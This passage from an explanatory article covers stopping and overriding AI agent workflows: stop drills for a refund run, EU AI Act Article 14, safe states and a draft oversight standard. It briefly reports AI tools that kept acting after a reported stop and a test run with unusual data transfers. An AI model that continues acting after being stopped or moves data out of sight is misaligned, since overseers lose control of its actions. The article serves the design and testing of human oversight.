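3. Someone checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

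A green light on a dashboard does not prove that an override worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a comparable test for military systems and recommends measuring how long it takes to withdraw authority everywhere. An average is not enough, because it can hide the occasional stop that comes too late. The article also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, after noticing unusual data transfers from a test in July 2026, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was fast enough to contain the problem there, but an hour could be too slow for the refund run, which takes only 20 minutes.

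All three articles argue for drills, but none reports results from one. Evidence for the individual checks therefore has to come from tests such as Khan's, in which tools kept acting after a reported stop.

For the refund run, a drill could use four workers, with one refund due to be retried in ten minutes. After pressing stop, the tester tries the revoked payment key, asks each worker to confirm that it has stopped, and watches the payment service's list of refunds. The tester has to keep watching for longer than the longest retry delay, because a drill that ended after one minute would pass even if the last refund went out nine minutes later.

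The wrong design can also pass a drill. Revoking every key at once would pass easily, even if it left a payment unrecorded, so the company also needs to apply the consistency rules after the drill.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a duty closely related to these tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets people oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state", and to decide to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duty varies with the risk and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation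 that uses it to carry out.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other group is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Refunding customers is not among these uses, so Article 14 would probably not cover the example company's workflow. It could cover a similar one that assessed people's credit applications.

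The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### What is a safe state?

Article 14 does not define a safe state. In a non-binding guide, Spain's supervisory agency for AI interprets the clause as requiring a mechanism or a procedure for deactivating the system, or both (AESIA, 2025). That reading is too narrow for the refund run, because a deactivated run can still leave a payment without its entry.

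The industrial stop categories don't settle the question either, since they cover only how a machine halts and whether it keeps its power.

A more specific European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. The draft's published table of contents lists separate clauses on overriding, reversing and "safe state transition". All three start on the same page, so the first two together take up less than a page.

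The final standard could matter a good deal. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, a system built to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector. A general standard can require a builder to define a safe state, but it can hardly specify that a refund must never exist without its entry.

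### What the builder still has to decide

The least settled question is what Article 14 means by reversing a system's output. A bank employee can reverse a recommendation to reject a loan before anyone acts on it, but the meaning is less clear for a tool call that has already paid 83 people. Reversing that could mean recording that the decision was wrong or recovering the money. The article does not require every effect to have an inverse or a compensation, and it does not specify who pays when neither exists.

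Other texts have similar gaps. The Singapore Consensus companion report includes reversal in its principle of interruptibility, but only as a recommendation. Eurasia Review cites a declaration on military AI that 47 states had endorsed by November 2023. The declaration commits governments to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but deactivating a system does not undo what it has already done.

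If a company built a high-risk workflow shaped like the refund run, it would have to answer these questions itself:

| Question | What Article 14 provides | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the run end? | "In a safe state" | Between customers; after a forced stop, with every unfinished step on a list |
| How long may a stop take? | No time limit | Ten seconds, then a forced stop |
| What happens to requests already sent? | No specific rule | Check each one with the service and block repeats until its outcome is known |
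| Which finished effects can a person reverse? | "Reverse the output" | Restore entries, recover or write off payments, and send corrections for emails |
| When may the run resume? | No specific rule | After a person has compared the records and renewed the approvals |

The company can write these answers as rules that ordinary code can check, and use them to judge the 12 interruption runs. One such rule is "Ten seconds after a stop, no worker can send a payment, and every refund has an entry or appears on the supervisor's list." Each run will either pass or fail this rule, whereas "The system halts safely" is too vague to test.

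The rules for reversal also need to state which actions the provider cannot undo. A provider that promises to reverse emails has to either hold each email until a person has had a chance to intervene, or tell the user in advance that only a correction is possible after sending.
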